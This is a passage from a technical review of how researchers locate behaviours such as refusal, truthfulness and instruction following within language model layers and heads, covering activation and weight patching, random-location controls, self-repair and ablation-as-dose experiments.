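He then replaced the base model's activations at one layer with those of the instruct model and measured Δ again. Patches at middle layers raised Δ most. Patching base activations into the instruct model had little effect, and so did patching in random activations.

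He concludes that alignment is confined to a bottleneck in the middle layers. He supports this with a LASSO regression that predicts the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. LASSO penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient (−0.18).

The regression is weak evidence for a bottleneck. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their distances are probably correlated, and LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. The coefficient is also negative, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. Chaudhury doesn't explain why that should happen at the layer that carries alignment.

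The weak effect of late patches is also puzzling. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream at every token, then at the last layer it would make the base model nearly identical to the instruct model, so it should produce nearly the full effect of the training. A higher peak in the middle layers would mean that a mixture of the two models favours the preferred answers more strongly than the instruct model does. The result is easier to understand if the patch replaces only part of the stream, but the paper doesn't make clear what the patch leaves out.

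Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers a single pair of models and part of one dataset. The instruct model has also learned to hold conversations and follow instructions, so the patches transfer these abilities along with any preference for safer answers.

### Where the weights changed and where the signal passes

Patching a layer's activations can transfer a behaviour even when copying that layer's weights does not, because the activations also carry the effects of changes in earlier layers. Suppose training causes an MLP neuron in layer 2 to write a signal into the residual stream when the user asks for capital letters, and an attention head in layer 12 could already move such signals to the end of the prompt before training. Copying the head's activation into the untrained model transfers the signal, but copying the head's weights has no effect because the untrained model produces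 no signal for the head to move. A weight transplant would have to include the neuron in layer 2.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on instruction following. They used the base and instruct versions of three Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and six kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas.

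They first computed a vector for each instruction, the average difference in the residual stream with and without it. They chose the layer where adding this vector did most to make the base model comply, which was in the middle or later part of the network. The similarity between the stream at that layer and the vector, F, shows whether the model has registered the instruction. They scored each attention head and each MLP neuron, c, by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

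E(c) = (F with c copied − F of the base model) / (F of the instruct model − F of the base model)

For example, if F is 0.1 in the base model, 0.5 in the instruct model and 0.14 after copying one neuron's weights, that neuron closes 10% of the gap.

Copying activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified MLP neurons in the early ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues then tested both groups on the capital-letters task. Disabling a few of the heads ruined the instruct model's performance, but copying those heads into the base model recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and copying them restored much more of the behaviour. The researchers describe three stages, in which early neurons produce a signal, middle heads gather and route it, and late neurons turn it into the required text.

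If refusal works in the same way, steering would work best in the middle layers, where the signal passes through, while a weight edit meant to reproduce the training would work best in earlier layers. The evidence is limited to instruction following, and to six tasks for which the researchers could find a reliable vector.

The scores also combine how much training changed a neuron with how sensitive F is to changes in it, which the theory section treated separately. Testing every neuron separately takes too long in larger models, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues screened them with an approximation that multiplies the change in each weight by F's sensitivity to that weight. Early neurons have more layers after them to amplify a change, so part of their lead may come from sensitivity rather than from larger changes during training. The approximation and the exact method agreed on 80% of the top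 1,000 neurons in the smallest model, but only about half in the other two.

### Matrices that read and matrices that write

Training can also change either what a layer responds to or what it adds to the residual stream. The query and key matrices in attention read from the residual stream to determine which tokens to attend to, while the output matrices of attention and the MLP write results back into it. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) compares seven base models with 14 aligned versions to measure how alignment training changes each group of matrices.

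They measured the direction of each change, regardless of its size. For matrices that read from the residual stream, they used the 50 directions along which a layer's inputs vary most. For matrices that write to it, they used the 50 directions to which the model's final output step responds most strongly. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random change would have about 1.2% of its squared size in any 50 directions. A score of 1 means that a change has this share in the chosen directions, and a score of 2 means it has twice as much.

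Changes to the reading matrices scored 2.08 on average, and changes to the writing matrices scored 1.10. Alignment training therefore changes both groups, but only the changes to the reading matrices clearly favour the main directions. About 97% of the change to the reading matrices still lies outside those directions.

The pattern follows from how training computes weight updates. For a matrix that turns an input a into an output, the gradient is a sum over tokens of δaᵀ, where δ is the direction in which the output should move. A reading matrix receives the residual stream as a, and the stream varies mostly along a few directions regardless of the training objective. For a writing matrix, only δ is a direction in the stream, and late in training it rarely points along the directions that most affect the output step.

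If this explanation is right, the pattern shouldn't be specific to alignment, and Ruscio and Thompson found that it isn't. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the changes to the reading matrices scored 3.30 over the last part of ordinary pretraining. They then trained copies of one checkpoint in three ways. The scores were 6.91 for continued training on ordinary text, 3.52 for imitation of good answers and 3.74 for training on preferences between answers. (The preference-trained copy did not reliably learn the preferences, so its score says little about successful alignment.)

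They also tested whether either group is necessary by training only one group at a time, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Training only the reading matrices gave 83% of the improvement from training all groups together, and training only the writing matrices gave 98%. Training only a third group, which includes the matrices that feed the MLP, worked as well as training all of them.

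This changes how to interpret the MLP weights' high score in the transplants. RealSafe's training could change every matrix, and it left most of what can be transplanted in the MLPs. The same training restricted to attention might have produced refusals from attention weights instead, although Ruscio and Thompson measured general improvement on example answers, not refusal. The layers where training puts a behaviour may be similarly flexible. In the image experiments of the previous section, models with their first six layers frozen learned their task almost as well as models that could change every layer.

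## Controls: random locations and self-repair

If training can put the same behaviour in different parts of a model, an edit might also work in many parts, including some that the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour. An experimenter who edits only the suspected layers can't rule this out. The obvious control is to make the same edit elsewhere in the model.

### Sixteen heads chosen by a probe

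Wang and Veitch ran this control for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They started from inference-time intervention, a steering method by Li, Patel and colleagues (2024). They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

The method runs the model on questions with true and false answers and trains a probe on the output of every head. It selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a steering vector to the output of each. The vector points from the head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones.

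Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, since a model could avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. For the control, they picked 16 heads at random, computed steering vectors in the same way and tried a range of strengths, repeating this 16 times. Steering the probed heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

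This is weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness is located in the probed heads, because the choice of heads and the steering vectors both come from the same activations. If a probe can hardly tell true answers from false ones at some head, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers there may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have failed only because their steering vectors were bad.

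### The best edit at each location

Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the computed vectors with trained edits. They paired true and false answers to the same question, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and trained a rank-one edit to make the true answer more probable relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit adds

(a·o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ

to the residual stream. Here o is the combined output of the layer's heads, Wₕ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h, and bₕ acts as that head's steering vector. Setting bₕ to zero for all other heads confines the edit to the chosen ones.

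An edit to all the heads did far better than the original steering method. A trained edit at the 16 probed heads did about as well as the edit to all the heads. In many cases, so did trained edits at the random heads, which had seemed useless before.

Editing sixteen heads might give enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads, again picked at random. The edits at five of these heads worked as well as tuning the full model, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

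The single-head result helps to explain the earlier one. If about a fifth of all heads work this well alone, a random set of 16 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, so the probed heads could hardly have outperformed random sets.

### From "editing here works" to "the behaviour is here"

A successful edit is evidence of location only if the same edit would have been less likely to succeed elsewhere. Suppose one head held truthfulness and editing it always worked. Edits at other heads work about 21% of the time, so a success multiplies the odds that the edited head is the one holding truthfulness by about 4.8. If the probability was one in 1,024 before the edit, it is about one in 210 afterwards. Edits to sets of 16 heads are likely to succeed almost anywhere, so their success is very weak evidence of location.

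"Location" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is located wherever an edit can change it, so every successful edit locates the behaviour by definition. In the strongest sense, the location is unique or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require the strong sense. Wang and Veitch allow that there may be useful senses in between, but they see no useful sense in which a location could be no better than a random one.

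Trained edits at the probed heads had one advantage, which was slightly better multiple-choice scores. These scores depend on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not on what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers only one behaviour in one old model. Nineteen of the 24 single heads did not match full tuning, so the choice of head seems to matter, even if probes don't identify the ones that did.

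Wang and Veitch also set no common limit on the size of the edits. They used a learning rate 20 times as high for single heads as for all heads together, and a larger edit could have made up for a badly placed head. Their result shows that editing any one of many heads can be sufficient, but some heads may still need a much smaller edit than others.

The edits are also not fully confined to their heads, because a·o depends on all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at a random head can therefore depend on the output of a probed head in the same layer.

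For depth profiles, the most important question is how the heads where an edit works are distributed across layers. If they make up a fifth of the heads in every layer, an editor could choose almost any layer. If they are all in layers 10 to 20, depth matters, even though no single head does. Training edits at a few hundred single heads would probably show how they are distributed.

### Random places in other models

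Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with trained edits at random whole layers of a current language model. The closest test, in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), compares three ways of choosing layers for a trained fact editor in Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by causal tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. On the paper's stricter test of generalisation, the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively. The choice of layers therefore made little difference to whether an edit succeeded, but it affected generalisation more.

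Experiments on attention heads are less favourable to Wang and Veitch's conclusion. *LoFiT* (2024) trains a constant steering vector at each selected head. Editing heads selected by its own method or by probes consistently works better than editing random heads, and it also works better than editing a whole layer. Constant vectors are less flexible than Wang and Veitch's edits, which may explain the difference.

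*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) trained small weight edits at 28 attention heads of a model that handles images and text. In one version of its test, accuracy rose from 22.4% before training to 37.4% with the chosen heads and 34.4% with random ones, so random heads gave 80% of the gain achieved with the chosen heads. Another method of choosing heads reached 32.9%, which was lower than random choice.

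Similar results come from unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge. However, *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that unlearning can be reversed, so a successful edit may only have suppressed the knowledge.

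### Removing a part

Removing part of a model tests whether that part is necessary for a behaviour, whereas adding a behaviour tests whether a location is sufficient for it. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) identified four heads in a vision-language model that attend closely to the relevant part of an image. Disabling them lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while disabling four random heads lowered it only to 73.5%. Here the random control supports the claim about location, and the result isn't circular because accuracy wasn't used to select the heads.

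But removal can make an important part look unimportant, because later layers may make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and compared two effects on the score of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that score, and the total effect is how much the score changes once the replacement has passed through all later layers.

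For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers lose an input they may need. In some examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses offset about 70% of the loss.

Self-repair can therefore reverse the ranking of layers. Suppose layer 16 adds 10 points to the right answer's score and layer 31 adds 4. If later layers restore 70% of the loss from removing layer 16 and none of the loss from removing layer 31, the score falls by 3 points in the first case and 4 in the second.

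Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs when a single attention head is removed, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even made the correct word more likely.

Rushing and Nanda trace part of the repair to normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation divides what is left by a smaller number. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the smaller divisor scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2%, it becomes 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this estimate rough, and elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair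 instead.

Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. If the head adds 1 point and such a neuron takes away 0.7, removing the head also ends the cancellation, and the score falls by only 0.3.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. On their account, the compensating parts counteract the signal of the part being ablated all the time, including before the ablation. Removing the signal ends that counteraction and does not switch on a backup.

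They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons that were central to the verdict. They then varied the neuron's activation between its value for a statement and its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. A dose λ of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two. For each later direction r, such as the output of one neuron, they measured its contribution to the correct verdict and found roughly a straight line:

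Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

For example, a direction with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −1 normally and +0.5 when the signal is removed. Someone who tested only full removal would see a rise of 1.5 and might conclude that a backup had switched on. Removing half the signal distinguishes the two explanations. If the relationship is linear, the contribution will be −0.25, but if a backup responds only to a severe loss, it will still be −1.

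Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to three doses and used them to predict the responses at +0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope "counterweights" and the 16 with a positive slope "relays". Relays pass the signal on. On another task in GPT-2 Small, seven of ten heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

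Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. This may not contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the signal with another natural value, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

The evidence is good for this task, but claiming that a single explanation covers all self-repair goes much further. The four main models gave one-word verdicts, and the experimenters selected the later directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The central neurons' share of the verdict, 53 to 57%, also needs careful interpretation because it comes from inverting their signal. If the whole response is linear, removing the signal would have only half the effect.

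### Why a window may work

Self-repair could also explain why editing a window of layers succeeds. Suppose layer 12 adds 10 points to the model's score on a fact, and layer 15 would add 7 if layer 12 were removed. Removing layer 12 then lowers the score by 3 points, removing layer 15 doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 10. The window seems to hold much more of the fact than its layers do separately, although the model normally uses only layer 12. A wide window can therefore do well because it leaves fewer layers to compensate, even if the behaviour isn't spread across it.

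Compensation may also help explain why a bell-curve edit works better than a single-layer push for adding a behaviour, because the bell curve's later pushes replace what the layers have cancelled. An experimenter could test this by repeating the single-layer push while holding the later layers' outputs at their normal values. If the single-layer push then worked as well as the bell-curve edit, compensation would explain the bell curve's advantage.

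*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports an experiment of this kind for refusal, with the opposite result. Resetting later MLPs to their normal outputs substantially weakened the effect of an earlier change in attention, more than resetting later attention did. The later MLPs were mostly passing the change on, so compensation can't be assumed for every behaviour.

### The controls that a location claim needs

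A convincing claim that a behaviour is located in certain layers needs four controls:

- The experimenter should train the best edit at the chosen layers and at many random sets of the same size, with equal effort on each. Otherwise the chosen layers may win because the method of computing the edit suits them.
- All the edits should have the same budget, by a stated measure. Training can otherwise hide a bad location behind a larger edit.
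- The experimenter should remove the signal as well as add it, at several doses, and measure how later layers respond.
- The comparison should include side effects, ideally by matching edits that do equal damage to everything else.

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) shows how the last control can work in a model that generates music. When both methods preserved the original audio equally well, steering a few selected layers had a stronger effect than steering all of them. Steering every layer except the selected ones often had no benefit. But the steering vectors were computed rather than trained, so trained edits at the other layers might still have worked.

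The main experiments on depth profiles have used these controls unevenly:

| Experiment | Trained edits at random layers | Equal budget | Removal as well as addition | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty steering (Góral and colleagues) | No, but random shares of strength | Yes | No | No |
| Fact editing with CAKE (Liu and Zhang) | No, but shuffled layer weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| The linear ramp (Wang, Favero and colleagues) | No, but training with some layers frozen | Yes, on ImageNet | Partly, by shrinking updates | Yes |
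| Weight transplants (*Localizing Safety Alignment*) | No, but every block of four layers | Blocks of equal size | No | Yes |

None of these studies trained separate edits at random layers. Góral and colleagues' random profile is closest to Wang and Veitch's first comparison, in which computed vectors made the probed heads look special. Góral and colleagues also trained a small weight edit for honesty, which did worse than the bell curve in both models. But they trained it towards the same honest and dishonest targets used to derive the steering vectors, so it may have been far from the best possible edit.

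An experimenter would need many random sets of layers, not just one or two, to know whether a chosen set is unusual, because the transplant scores vary so much. Within the favoured block of RealSafe, layers 8 to 11, the researchers also copied single layers and pairs. Copying layers 8 and 10 together produced 7 refusals out of 30 on one group of prompts, as many as copying the whole block. On another group, the same pair produced none, while layer 8 alone produced 5.

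Even together, the four controls can't show where an ordinary model stores a behaviour, because the true location is unknown. *LACUNA* addresses this by planting knowledge in known parameters and testing whether unlearning methods target them. The same approach could test depth profiles. An experimenter could train honesty into layers 10 to 14 of one copy of a model and layers 24 to 28 of another, then steer both with the same set of bell curves. If a curve centred on layer 16 worked best in both copies, its success would be weak evidence of where honesty had been trained.
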